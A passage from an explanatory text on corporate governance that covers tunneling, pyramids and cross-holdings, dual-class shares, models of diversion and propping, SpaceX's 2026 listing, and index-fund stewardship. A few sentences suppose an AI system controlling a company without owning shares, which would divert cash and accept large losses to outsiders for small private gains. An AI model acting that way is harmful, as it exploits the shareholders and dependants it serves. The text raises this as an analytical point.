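A newer study of Indian groups, *Do Creditor Rights Reduce Tunneling?* (Gai, Singh and Sundaram, 2025), looks directly at dealings between related companies. It examines a bankruptcy reform that strengthened lenders' rights, comparing companies in financial trouble with others, before and after the reform, in states with slower and faster courts. The reform led borrowers to cut their bank debt, dividends and financial dealings with related companies, which Gai and colleagues interpret as a fall in tunneling. Some of those dealings may have been honest loans within a group, so the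 size of the fall does not measure how much money the controllers had been taking.

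## Pyramids and shares with unequal votes

The Indian families in the tunneling studies could gain by moving profits because they controlled companies in which they held only a small share of the cash-flow rights. A controller can separate control from cash-flow rights by controlling one company through another, by having companies own each other's shares, or by giving some shares more votes than others. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) shows that each device can in principle reduce the controller's cash-flow rights almost to zero while leaving it in full control.

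### Stacked companies

A *pyramid* is a chain of companies in which each owns a controlling stake in the next. Suppose a family owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 51% of company C, which owns the factories. Every share has one vote. The family elects A's board, which decides how A votes in B, and B's board decides how B votes in C. If C pays a dividend of 100 and each company passes on whatever it receives, B gets 51, A gets about 26 and the family gets about 13.

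In general, the controller's share of the cash flow at the bottom is the product of the stakes along the chain:

a = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

A fourth company held at 51% would reduce the family's share to 6.8%. Outside shareholders of C own 49% of it directly. The outside shareholders of A and B, whose money helped buy C, in effect own another 37.7%.

Real pyramids often use stakes below 51%, because a smaller block is enough for control when the other shareholders are scattered. In the 1990s the family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing owned 35% of Cheung Kong, which owned 44% of its main operating company, Hutchison Whampoa. This chain gave the family about 15% of Hutchison's cash flow. La Porta and colleagues found that pyramids were the most common way to separate control from cash-flow rights.

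### Companies that own each other

*Cross-holdings* are stakes that companies in the same group own in one another. Suppose a controller owns 10% of each of two companies, and each company owns 41% of the other. The controller directs the votes of both, so it has 51% of the votes in each. Outsiders own the remaining 49%. Dividends on the 41% only circulate inside the group, and in the end all the money goes to the controller and the outsiders, in the ratio of 10 to 49. The controller's share is 10/59, or about 17%. With a direct stake s and a cross-holding h, the formula is

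a = s / (1 − h)

Cross-holdings also make it harder to see who is in charge. The Thai group Charoen Pokphand directly owned only 2% of CP Northeastern, an agricultural company. But it also owned 33% of CP Feedmill, which owned 57% of CP Northeastern and was partly owned by another company in the group. Together, these stakes entitled the parent to about 22% of CP Northeastern's cash flow.

### Shares with extra votes

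Shares with unequal votes, or *dual-class shares*, require only one company, unlike a pyramid. The New York Stock Exchange began refusing to list non-voting shares in 1926, after academics criticised a wave of them. Since 1994, American stock exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of shares, but a company that is already listed may not reduce its existing shareholders' votes.

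Controllers can combine pyramids with shares that carry unequal votes. In 1990, trusts of Sweden's Wallenberg family held about 20% of the equity and 40% of the votes in a holding company called Investor. Investor held 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7% of its equity. The trusts' share of Electrolux's profits through Investor was therefore less than 1.4%.

### When a worse project pays

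Bebchuk and colleagues work out what a small stake does to a controller's choice between two projects, X and Y. Each project has a total value V. Part of it is the controller's private benefit B, and the rest is cash flow that all shareholders share. A controller with a share a of the cash-flow rights prefers X if

a(V_X − B_X) + B_X > a(V_Y − B_Y) + B_Y

which can be rearranged as

V_Y − V_X < ((1 − a) / a) × (B_X − B_Y)

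The controller will choose a less valuable project if the value lost is below (1 − a)/a times the extra private benefit.

Suppose the controller has 10% of the cash-flow rights and would get 5 more in private benefits from X than from Y. The controller will accept X even if it is worth up to 45 less in total, because 0.9/0.1 is 9 and 9 times 5 is 45. At that limit, the shared cash flow is 50 lower, since 45 is lost and 5 goes to the controller. The controller breaks even, losing 5 in dividends and gaining 5 in private benefits, while the outsiders lose 45.

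| Controller's share of cash flow | Largest loss of value that a private gain of 5 can justify |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 13.3% (the bottom of the pyramid above) | 33 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 5% | 95 |

The temptation grows much faster than the stake shrinks. An AI system that ran a company without owning any shares would have a = 0, so the formula would set no limit. Such a system would gain by accepting any loss to the company for the smallest private benefit, unless something other than ownership restrained it.

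The same reasoning applies to keeping money inside the company. Suppose control of a factory gives the controller a private benefit equal to 5% of the factory's value. A controller with half of the cash-flow rights will sell the factory and distribute the money if the price is more than 5% above its value. A controller with 10% of the rights will do so only if the price is more than 45% above its value. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore predict that companies whose controllers hold a small share of the cash-flow rights will grow too large and pay out too little, which would seriously hurt people who lived on dividends.

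The model assumes that neither the law nor concern for reputation restrains the controller. Some evidence fits the model. Claessens and co-authors found that Asian companies in pyramids had a lower market value relative to their assets than similar independent companies. But the pyramids may not have caused the difference, since less valuable companies may be more likely to end up in them.

### The case for unequal votes

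Dual-class shares have become more common in the United States, where investors can see the terms before they buy. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) covers 3,290 companies that went public there between 2000 and 2025. The proportion that listed with unequal votes rose from about 10% to about 35%. Since 2020, most technology companies in the sample have listed this way, including nearly all of the largest.

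Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on company value inconclusive. Many studies compare companies by the gap between the insiders' votes and their cash-flow rights. But this gap also widens when insiders own less, so a low share price may reflect weak incentives rather than the extra votes. In a study by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, the only result that held up under every method was that companies were worth more when insiders had more of the cash-flow rights. This is consistent with the formula, in which the harm comes from the insiders' small stake.

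The effect of unequal votes also seems to depend on the company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 companies that listed with dual-class shares to similar companies with equal votes. Relative to their assets, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more than their matches at the end of the first year, but less from the seventh year onward. A study of Belgium, where parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934, found a similar pattern. Investors reacted positively to the abolition at companies that had introduced unequal votes later in life, and slightly negatively at companies that had always had them. None of these studies can fully rule out other differences between the companies.

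Some theories imply that unequal votes make it easier for control to change hands. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a better manager wants to buy control from someone who knows more about its prospects. If every share has one vote, the buyer may need 51% of the shares, and overestimating their value by a fifth would cost about 10. If 10% of the shares carry most of the votes, the same mistake would cost only 2. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner show that under fairly general conditions the smaller purchase makes a worthwhile sale more likely, because the controller has less opportunity to exploit what it knows.

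But the basic argument assumes that control brings no private benefits. When it does, Bebchuk and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose a controller has 20% of the cash-flow rights and takes just over half of the company's value as private benefits, and the law entitles the other shareholders to the same price per share as the controller. The controller will then refuse to sell even to a buyer who would double the company's value.

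The data on changes of control are also mixed. Adams and Ferreira find no sign that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies and found that boards replaced chief executives about equally often in both groups. But only 16% of the dual-class companies were acquired, against 32% of the others. A founder who steps down as chief executive can keep the votes, so turnover in that job is a poor measure of whether control has changed hands.

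### SpaceX goes public

The rocket and satellite company SpaceX went public in June 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February, so the public was also buying into an AI company. SpaceX accounted for the merger as one between companies under common control, which means that Musk was on both sides of it, though this does not show that the price was unfair. SpaceX's public shareholders are in much the same position as human shareholders might be in an AI-run company, although SpaceX is controlled by Musk rather than an AI.

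The offering closed on 15 June and raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The public bought Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a small group of insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82%. Adams and Ferreira put his share of the cash-flow rights at about 42%, while the share counts in the prospectus imply about 46%.

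Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Because one person has most of the votes, SpaceX does not have to follow Nasdaq's rule that only independent directors may set executives' pay. It plans no dividends for the foreseeable future, so investors can make money only if the share price rises.

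With over 40% of the cash-flow rights, Musk bears a large part of any loss he causes. By the formula, a private gain of 5 would justify a loss of only about 6 or 7. But he can sell most of his shares and keep control. Class B shares become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an outsider, so each such sale reduces the number of Class B votes. On the prospectus's figures, other people own about 0.48 billion Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could still elect most of the board with slightly more Class B shares than they have, less than 4% of all SpaceX shares. He would no longer have a majority of all the votes, but a private gain of 5 could then justify a loss of about 130. He has agreed not to sell for 366 days after the offering.

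Lucian Bebchuk, one of the law professors behind the project-choice model, and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University warn about this possibility in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026). They accept that investors may have good reason to trust Musk's strategy, but argue that someone who is good at making a company more valuable will not necessarily share the gains fairly. They point out that SpaceX's charter explicitly allows Musk to take business opportunities offered to the company, and they think he could also arrange deals with his other businesses, buy SpaceX's assets cheaply and obtain enormous pay awards.

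Bebchuk and Kastiel also worry that Musk, who was 54 when SpaceX listed, might still be in control at 84. After his death, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to trustees whom the prospectus does not name. Another of their concerns is that nothing obliges him to spend a minimum amount of time on the company. They argue only that investors should consider these risks when deciding what to pay, not that any of this will happen. Investors do not seem to have been put off, since the shares rose 19% on the first day of trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). They may trust Musk, or may expect enough growth to make up for whatever he takes.

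### Limits on lawsuits

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller can still sue, but Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, made such lawsuits harder in 2025. Delaware, the traditional home of large American companies, also relaxed its rules on controllers' deals that year. According to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), Texas favors rules that companies choose in advance over later review by judges with broad discretion.

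One of the new Texas rules lets a listed company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, for anyone who sues on its behalf. SpaceX chose 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach it, but buyers in the offering could do so on their own only if the owners of about three-fifths of the shares sold joined. SpaceX applies the same threshold to shareholder proposals. Shareholders who make one must also have owned their shares for six months and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support.

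Texas law also presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and in the company's interest. To win, a shareholder must overcome this presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. This applies even when the director or officer had a personal interest in the deal, so evidence of an unfair price would probably not be enough.

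SpaceX's bylaws send almost every dispute with shareholders to one Texas court, the Business Court. They also rule out jury trials and class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. If a court makes a final ruling that the Business Court cannot hear a case, private arbitrators decide it. According to the National Law Review, the SEC concluded in September 2025 that mandatory arbitration does not conflict with federal securities law. Without class actions, a shareholder who loses a few thousand dollars would usually spend more on a lawsuit than they could recover, and SpaceX warns investors that costs may exceed what they can win.

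Courts may not uphold all of these limits. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX acknowledges that its plan to keep federal securities claims out of federal court is untested.

### Time limits on extra votes

One proposed remedy is a *sunset clause*, a rule in the company's charter that ends the extra votes. In 2017, Bebchuk and Kastiel suggested ending them after a fixed time. This fits evidence that unequal votes do less harm, and perhaps some good, while a company is young. Cremers and co-authors favour a limit of at least seven years, because the companies in their sample began to lose their advantage at around that age.

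Sunset clauses are already common, but most let the controller decide whether the extra votes end. Kim and Michaely studied 920 dual-class companies and found that about two-thirds had a sunset clause. Most of these clauses took effect only if the controller sold shares or its stake fell below some level. Only 15% of the companies that had listed with dual-class shares between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal votes by the end of that period. SpaceX has the same type of clause, since its Class B shares lose their extra votes when their holder sells them but not with time. Kim and Michaely suggest limits that the controller cannot avoid, such as a maximum age or regular votes by holders of the lower-vote shares.

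Adams and Ferreira point out that a ban on dual-class shares might lead founders to sell fewer shares to the public. A strict time limit on extra votes could have a similar but weaker effect. Investors also have to obtain the limit before they buy, because once the company is listed, the controller can block any change to its extra votes.

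## Why many controllers do not take everything

The formula for a controller's choice of projects assumed that neither the law nor reputation restrains the controller. It therefore implied that a controller with a tiny stake would ruin the company for a small private gain. Real controllers usually leave something for the other shareholders. Even in Brazil, where buyers paid the highest premiums for control, investors paid for shares that came with no control.

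### The cost of diversion

In *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002) explain this restraint with a simple model. Taking money out of a company costs the controller something, even when it is legal. The controller may have to set up intermediary companies, for example, and risk losing in court.

Suppose the controller has a share a of the cash-flow rights, diverts a share s of the profit and pays out the rest as dividends. For each unit of profit, it ends up with

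a(1 − s) + s − ks²/2

The first term is the controller's dividends, the second is the money it diverts, and the third is what it spends on the diversion. The *cost of diversion*, k, is higher where law and enforcement are better. Because the third term contains s squared, the first units cost almost nothing to divert and each further unit costs more.

Each extra unit diverted brings the controller 1 but loses it a in dividends, for a gain of 1 − a. The extra cost is ks. The controller stops when the two are equal, at

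s = (1 − a) / k

or takes everything if this comes to more than 1. For the company that earns 100, the results are:

| Controller's stake (a) | Cost of diversion (k) | Diverted | Spent on diverting | Controller's total | Outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 64 of 80 |
| 20% | 1 | 80 | 32 | 52 | 16 of 80 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 of 80 |
| 60% | 4 | 10 | 2 | 62 | 36 of 40 |
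| 60% | 1 | 40 | 8 | 68 | 24 of 40 |

If k falls below 0.8, the controller with 20% still takes everything and spends less on doing so.

A larger stake reduces diversion most where the law is weak. Raising the stake from 20% to 60% cuts diversion by 40 percentage points when k is 1, but only 10 points when k is 4. A controller with no shares, as an AI system might be, would divert 25% when k is 4, only five points more than one with a 20% stake. The project-choice formula set no limit on such a controller because it left out the cost of diversion.

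The model covers a single year and treats k as given, although a powerful controller may be able to lower it. Only the share diverted matters, so a company with ten times the profit loses ten times as much.

### A test in 27 countries

If the model is right, investors should pay more for shares where the law protects them better and where the controller owns more of the company. La Porta and colleagues tested this on 539 large companies in 27 rich countries, each with a shareholder who held more than 10% of the votes. Most of the data came from 1995 and 1996. They measured value by *Tobin's q*, the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them, and used the assets' value in the accounts as the replacement cost.

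The typical q was 1.37 in common law countries and 1.20 in civil law countries. Common law countries also gave minority shareholders more rights, with a median score of 4 out of 6, compared with 2 in civil law countries. After allowing for sales growth and the controller's stake, La Porta and colleagues estimated that q was 0.28 higher in common law countries.

The controller's stake mattered much less. An increase from 20% to 30% was associated with a rise in q of 0.026 in civil law countries and 0.016 in common law countries, and the difference could be due to chance. But the model implies a small effect if diversion is fairly costly. When k is 4, the same increase in ownership reduces diversion from 20% to 17.5%. That would raise q by only about 0.03 at a company whose q would be 1.3 without diversion.

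The evidence on the law is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The advantage of common law was no longer statistically significant once La Porta and colleagues allowed for company size. A separate measure of law enforcement was not significant either, although k is supposed to reflect enforcement as well as rules. Individual countries also fit the pattern badly. Mexico scored 1 for shareholder rights and had a median q of 1.64, while Hong Kong scored 5 and had a median q of 1.16. Together, the variables explained less than 8% of the variation in q between companies.

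The test also cannot separate the incentive to leave money in the company from the power to take it, because controllers with more shares usually have more votes. La Porta and colleagues describe their results as indirect evidence that controllers take value from minority shareholders. They add that public scrutiny and concern for reputation give the largest companies other reasons for restraint, which makes the effect of the law harder to find.

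### The wish to sell more shares

Suppose a company earns 100 a year and its founder, who owns all 100 shares, sells 80 of them. If buyers expect the founder to divert 20 a year, they will pay for dividends of 64 a year, not 80. The founder then receives 28 a year, made up of 16 in dividends and the 12 left from the diverted money after spending 8 to divert it. Including what buyers pay for, the founder gets the equivalent of 92 a year instead of 100, so it bears the whole cost of diversion. It would be better off if it could convince buyers that it would not divert anything.

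*Going Public without Governance* (Gomes, 2000) models how a controller can credibly promise not to exploit minority shareholders, even without rules that protect them. The controller cares about its reputation because it wants to sell more shares later. As a result, share prices are higher and more companies go public.

For example, a controller might plan to sell 10 of its 20 shares next year to buyers who pay ten times the latest dividend. If the company pays out everything this year, each share receives 1 and sells for 10, so the sale brings 100. If the controller diverts 20, each share receives 0.8 and the sale brings 80. Diversion earns the controller 8 this year but costs it 20 in next year's sale.

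This restraint ends once the controller makes its last share sale, and buyers who expect this will pay less from the start. A controller that sells gradually has a reason to behave well for longer.

Some legal scholars, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, have argued that the details of company law hardly matter because companies can bind themselves in many ways. Much of the disagreement is about whether such commitments hold in a bad year. Johnson, in *Coase and the Reform of Securities Markets*, argues that they often don't. Shareholders can learn little from good treatment in a growing economy about how they will be treated in a downturn, and a controller can take value for a few years and then raise money from the market again.

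Johnson also notes that companies in common law countries pay higher dividends than those in civil law countries. If reputation made up for weak law, companies in civil law countries should pay high dividends to earn investors' trust. This is evidence against reputation as a general substitute for the law, though it may still restrain individual controllers.

### Family names and local trust

Controllers can also lose social standing by taking too much. A family whose name is on the company, and whose children will inherit it, may care what employees, bankers and neighbours think of it. This concern is hard to separate from financial motives, since a good name also makes it easier to borrow and sell shares.

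Many people in Britain bought shares in the early twentieth century, before statutes gave them much protection. *Ownership: Evolution and Regulation* (Franks, Mayer and Rossi, 2009) follows British companies through the century and attributes the wide spread of ownership mainly to companies issuing shares when they merged with others. Strong formal protection came only in the second half of the century.

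Franks and his co-authors suggest that shareholders relied on informal trust, though they call their evidence for this preliminary. Many companies listed on exchanges in their own cities, where investors could know the directors personally or by reputation. But the spread of ownership shows only that people were willing to hold shares, and they may have been wrong to trust some of the companies. Such trust is also harder to build when shareholders live all over the world.

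### Why controllers take more in bad years

In the model of La Porta and colleagues, the controller diverts profit that the company has already earned. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, use an earlier model in which the controller takes cash before the company invests it. If each unit invested becomes R units, a controller who takes one unit gives up aR in dividends. It therefore takes

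s = (1 − aR) / k

of the cash. (Friedman and colleagues define k the other way round, so that a higher value makes theft cheaper.) Suppose the company has 100 in cash and no debt, the controller owns half of the shares, and k is 1:

| What 100 would become if invested | Controller takes | Outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25 | 56 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 75 | 6 |

When the return falls by one-third, from 150 to 100, the outsiders lose more than half of their income. The controller takes more because it earns less on money left in the company. A controller with no shares would take the same amount every year, since good returns would give it no reason to leave money in the company.

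The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 was a large natural test of this idea. *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 1999) compared the emerging markets that were open to foreign capital and found that corporate governance, particularly the protection of minority shareholders, explained how far currencies and share prices fell better than standard macroeconomic measures did. One possible reason it gives is that worse prospects led managers to take more from their companies, which pushed prices down further.

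Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion. Johnson cites a study by Todd Mitton, which found that in the five Asian countries the crisis hit hardest, share prices fell further at companies with less transparent accounts. They also fell further where insiders owned more, although in the model a controller with a larger stake takes less. This may be because insiders with more shares also had more power. Other researchers found that share prices fell further at companies with weaker governance in Mexico's crisis of 1994–95 and Turkey's in 1998.

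The pattern recurred in later crises. The IMF (2016) reports that emerging economies with lower governance scores had more extreme capital outflows during the global financial crisis and again in 2013, when investors feared that the US central bank would buy fewer bonds. But countries with weak shareholder protection may have other weaknesses that frighten investors. Falling prices and capital flight are also evidence of what investors feared, not of how much controllers took.

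### When controllers put money in

Controllers sometimes use their own money to rescue a company, which economists call *propping*. In 1999 Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung Electronics, used some of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, a subsidiary near bankruptcy. The Thai group Charoen Pokphand apparently sold assets in Thailand and China to put cash into its listed Thai companies.

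Indonesia's Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to rescue listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines. But propping up one company can mean tunneling from another. When the group also moved money from a listed company in Hong Kong to one in Indonesia, some of the Hong Kong company's minority shareholders complained that they were paying for the rescue.

Friedman and colleagues attribute propping to the value of a company's future to its controller. Suppose a controller has half of the shares, k is 1, and the company must pay its lenders 30 or close for good. If 100 invested would become only 60, the controller would like to take 70, but the remaining 30 would become 18, too little to pay the lenders.

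The controller can limit itself to 50, so that the other 50 becomes exactly 30, or it can take all 100 and let the company close. After the cost of diversion, 50 is worth 37.5 to it and 100 is worth 50. It therefore keeps the company alive if its future dividends and future diversions are worth more than 12.5. As returns get worse, the future has to be worth more:

| What 100 would become if invested | Most the controller can take if the company is to survive | Future value needed to keep it alive |
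|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 28 |
| 30 | 0 | 50 |

If returns are lower still, the company can survive only if the controller puts in its own money. At some point doing so is no longer worthwhile, and the controller takes everything it can. Debt therefore makes the controller take less after a moderate shock and more after a severe one.

Debt commits the controller to rescuing the company after a moderate shock, which might explain why companies borrow heavily in countries where lenders cannot seize a defaulting company's assets. Friedman and colleagues found that Asian companies with weaker governance had more debt, but the pattern was much weaker in Western Europe.

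They also looked at share prices in the Asian crisis. They assumed that controllers can prop up a company more easily if it is in a pyramid, since money can move through a pyramid in both directions. Among 305 companies in the five worst-hit countries, those with more debt had larger falls in share price, but the link was less than half as strong for companies in pyramids. This may be because controllers propped them up, but companies in pyramids may also have had better access to bank loans. Overall, companies in pyramids had lower returns for shareholders after allowing for debt.

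Studies of China have found both tunneling and propping. *Tunneling or propping* (2011) reports that they occur in the same company at different times, depending on its finances. According to *Tunneling and propping up*, an analysis of Chinese companies' deals with related parties, there seems to be more tunneling than propping.

*Tunneling and propping* (2008), a theoretical study of pyramids, shows that outside investors may knowingly buy shares in a company whose controller will tunnel money out of it, because they expect the controller to save it from bankruptcy. The money taken works like an insurance premium, but the insurance is unreliable because the controller decides whether to pay out.

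### What each restraint needs

A stake in the profits restrains a controller only if taking money also costs something. If taking cost nothing (k = 0), even a controller with 99% of the shares would take everything, because it would gain 1 and lose only 0.99 in dividends for each unit taken. With k at 0.8, a controller with 20% still takes everything, while one with 60% takes half.

Reputation requires a future need for outsiders' money and enough patience to care about it. Suppose a controller can gain 8 a year by diverting money, but investors will then refuse to buy new shares from next year on. If the ability to sell shares is worth b a year to the controller, and it values one unit next year as much as d units today, it will stay honest only if

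d × b > 8

A patient controller with d at 0.9 holds back only if b is above about 8.9. One with d at 0.5, perhaps because it expects to lose control soon, holds back only if b is above 16. A company that can fund all its investments from its own profits doesn't need to sell shares, so b is zero and this reason for restraint disappears. A very profitable AI-run company could be in that position.

Propping also requires the controller to have a long horizon and to lose something valuable if the company closes. Social ties restrain the controller only if it cares about the opinion of people who would disapprove of what it does.

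A deep recession weakens several of these restraints at once. Returns fall, few investors want new shares, and the company's future is worth less to its controller. Courts don't depend on a company's prospects in this way, but Johnson notes that in a crisis governments may decide to protect entrepreneurs instead of investors, and that this is one interpretation of what happened in Malaysia.

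## Why scattered and passive owners rarely defend themselves

A stake in the profits, concern for reputation and social ties can restrain a controller without any effort from the other shareholders. Those shareholders can also defend themselves by voting, making proposals or suing, but they rarely do because the effort usually outweighs what each could gain. Economists call this a *collective action problem*. All the owners would benefit if one of them did the work, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

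### When a vote is worth studying

An owner who thinks only of money will study a proposal before voting on it if

p × s × V > c

where p is the chance that the owner's votes decide the result, s is the owner's share of the company, V is the value at stake and c is the cost of studying the proposal.

Suppose someone owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and a proposal would change the company's value by 1%, or $10 billion. The owner's share of that change is $100, so studying the proposal can be worth at most $100. But such a small holding almost never decides a vote. If the chance that it does is one in 100,000, studying the proposal is worth a tenth of a cent. That is too little to justify the work, since Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, estimate that evaluating one company takes at least hundreds of pages of reading a year.

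A bigger owner has more at stake and a better chance of deciding the vote. If that chance is proportional to the number of votes, an owner with ten times as many shares has a hundred times as much reason to study a proposal. But when a controller holds most of the votes, everyone else has no chance of deciding the outcome and gains nothing by studying the proposal, unless the rules require separate approval from the minority.

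### What an index fund manager gains

Funds can pool many small holdings into a large one. Bebchuk and Hirst report that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together vote about 25% of the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and estimate that this could reach 40% within two decades. Universal basic capital might give citizens index funds, which charge very low fees because they employ nobody to pick shares. But new AI companies might grow very large before any index included them.

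A manager whose funds hold 8% of the trillion-dollar company votes $80 billion of its shares. A 1% rise in the company's value is worth $800 million to the funds' investors. If the manager charges 0.05% a year, its fees rise by $400,000 a year. If it expects to keep those fees indefinitely and discounts future money at 10% a year, they are worth $4 million today, or half a percent of what its investors gain. In general, the manager's part is

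annual fee rate / discount rate

If the fund manager's votes were certain to decide the matter, it would spend up to $4 million to get the decision right, while its investors would want it to spend up to $800 million. Competition does little to close this gap, because rival funds that track the same index hold the same shares and gain just as much from a better decision. Bebchuk and Hirst add that managers have reasons to side with company executives, including business ties with those companies and fear of political backlash if they use their power openly.

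Bebchuk and Hirst also measured what the three managers did to monitor companies, vote and talk to executives, which the industry calls *stewardship*. The staff numbers date from 2019:

| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide (approximate) | 11,200 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| Estimated staff cost as a share of fees | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
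| Working days a year per $1 billion held | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Companies with no private contact in a year (2017–2019 average) | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Votes against executives' pay at S&P 500 companies (2012–2018 average) | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The figures for working days assume that staff divide their time in proportion to the value of each holding. An $80 billion holding at BlackRock would then get about 300 days a year, more than one full-time employee works. BlackRock's median holding in an S&P 500 company, $1.6 billion, would get about six days. The largest companies may therefore get proper attention while most others get very little.

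The three largest managers of active funds, which choose which shares to buy, voted against 9% of pay plans. These managers may have been too critical, but Bebchuk and Hirst cite four other studies that also found index funds more favourable to management. One of these studied board elections with rival candidates.

The three managers' voting guidelines rely on standards that are easy to check. Vanguard, for example, may oppose a director who serves on five boards or misses too many meetings. The guidelines take business performance into account only when there is a rival candidate. A company could meet all these standards while overpaying its controlling shareholder for parts.

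### Large funds as judges

Kahan and Rock (2019) argue in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* that fund managers should not be compared with an owner of the same stake, because they do not own the shares. They compare fund managers with other real shareholders instead. In 2017 the hedge fund Trian tried to win Nelson Peltz a seat on the board of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Vanguard's funds held about $17 billion of the company's shares. If the result changed the share price by 1%, Vanguard's fees would change by about $109,000 a year, or $1.1 million over ten years. A person with $110 million of the shares would gain or lose the same $1.1 million.

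But Vanguard had about 150 times as many votes as that person, so it was far more likely to decide the result. Kahan and Rock again assume that a voter's chance of doing so is proportional to its votes, so an individual would need about $1.3 billion of the shares to have as much reason as Vanguard to vote carefully. They also point out that a large manager can study a general question, such as whether a company should elect its whole board every year, and use the answer at thousands of companies. They concede that index fund managers are less suited to judging how well a particular business is run.

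Kahan and Rock make a good case that few shareholders have stronger incentives to monitor companies than large fund managers do. But people who depend on dividends need someone to monitor enough, and even the manager with the best incentives may do too little.

Activist investors may fill part of the gap. Kahan and Rock summarise a model by Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon in which activist hedge funds find badly run companies and propose changes. If the executives resist, the large funds decide the outcome. The activist pays for the research because it has a concentrated stake. Trian held about $3.5 billion of Procter & Gamble, so a 1% rise was worth $35 million to it and its investors. The company announced that it had narrowly won the shareholder vote against Trian's Nelson Peltz, but he joined the board a few months later. The share price had risen by about 40% by June 2019, though this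 does not show that he caused the rise.

Activists now get most of their board seats without a vote. According to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), only one board contest at American companies worth $250 million or more had gone to a vote by 1 June 2026, and the challenger won. In the first quarter, activists won 41 of their 45 seats by settlement. The threat of a vote can evidently be enough to win seats where no shareholder has a majority. An activist may also have interests of its own. Biglari Holdings, whose own shareholders had sued over its chief executive's pay, campaigned in 2026 against two directors of the restaurant company Jack in the Box and lost.

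### Lawyers paid from the award

Class actions spare small shareholders the cost of suing, because the lawyers take their fee from whatever they win. If 100,000 people have each lost $500, their joint claim for $50 million is worth a law firm's time. Bebchuk and Hirst counted 408 American securities class actions that settled for more than $10 million each between 2007 and 2018, for a total of about $43 billion. Those figures don't show what share of their losses investors recovered.

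Like fund managers, the lawyers have different incentives from the shareholders. Suppose a company offers $60 million to settle, and a trial would probably bring $100 million but cost the lawyers another $10 million in work. With a 20% fee, the lawyers earn $12 million by settling and $10 million by going to trial. They will prefer to settle, even though the shareholders would then get $48 million instead of $80 million.

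American courts therefore appoint a *lead plaintiff*, an investor who supervises the lawyers and ideally has a lot at stake. None of the three big index fund managers took that role in any of the 408 cases. A manager that keeps 1% of a gain rarely profits from serving as lead plaintiff. The three managers sometimes sued separately, but Bebchuk and Hirst say critics of their argument found only a handful of examples.

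Companies can try to close this route in their bylaws, as SpaceX has done. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, may oppose the director who chairs the governance committee at a newly listed company with a mandatory arbitration clause, according to EIN Presswire's *Key Considerations for the 2026 Proxy Season*. At a company like SpaceX, the controlling shareholder can re-elect that director anyway.

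### Letting fund investors choose

If fund managers have weak incentives, one alternative is to let fund investors decide how to vote their portion of the shares, which lawyers call *pass-through voting*. Bebchuk and Hirst oppose it. An investor in an S&P 500 fund would face thousands of proposals a year and know little about most of them. Companies would also have less reason to listen to a fund manager who no longer controlled the votes. Pass-through voting would return the decision to people like the $10,000 owner, for whom studying a vote is worth a fraction of a cent.

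BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have begun to let some of their investors choose from a few ready-made voting policies, so those investors don't have to make thousands of separate decisions. Bebchuk and Hirst anticipated such schemes and doubted that they would help much. General principles leave many particular votes undecided, and investors who choose someone else to decide need to know how well that person votes.

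*2026 Proxy Season Trends* reports that the large index managers' blocs of votes are breaking up and that voting decisions are less centralised. This makes results harder to predict, which is one reason companies and activists prefer to settle. Splitting the votes may give investors more say, but it also weakens the one group of outside shareholders large enough to decide a contest.

The law professor Dorothy Lund makes a more drastic proposal, that index funds should not vote at all. This would strengthen insiders, because if funds with 25% of the shares stopped voting, insiders with 20% would hold almost 27% of the remaining votes. Lund also suggests counting the funds' votes in the same proportions as those of the other outside shareholders, but Bebchuk and Hirst doubt that those shareholders are better informed.

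### Firms that sell voting advice

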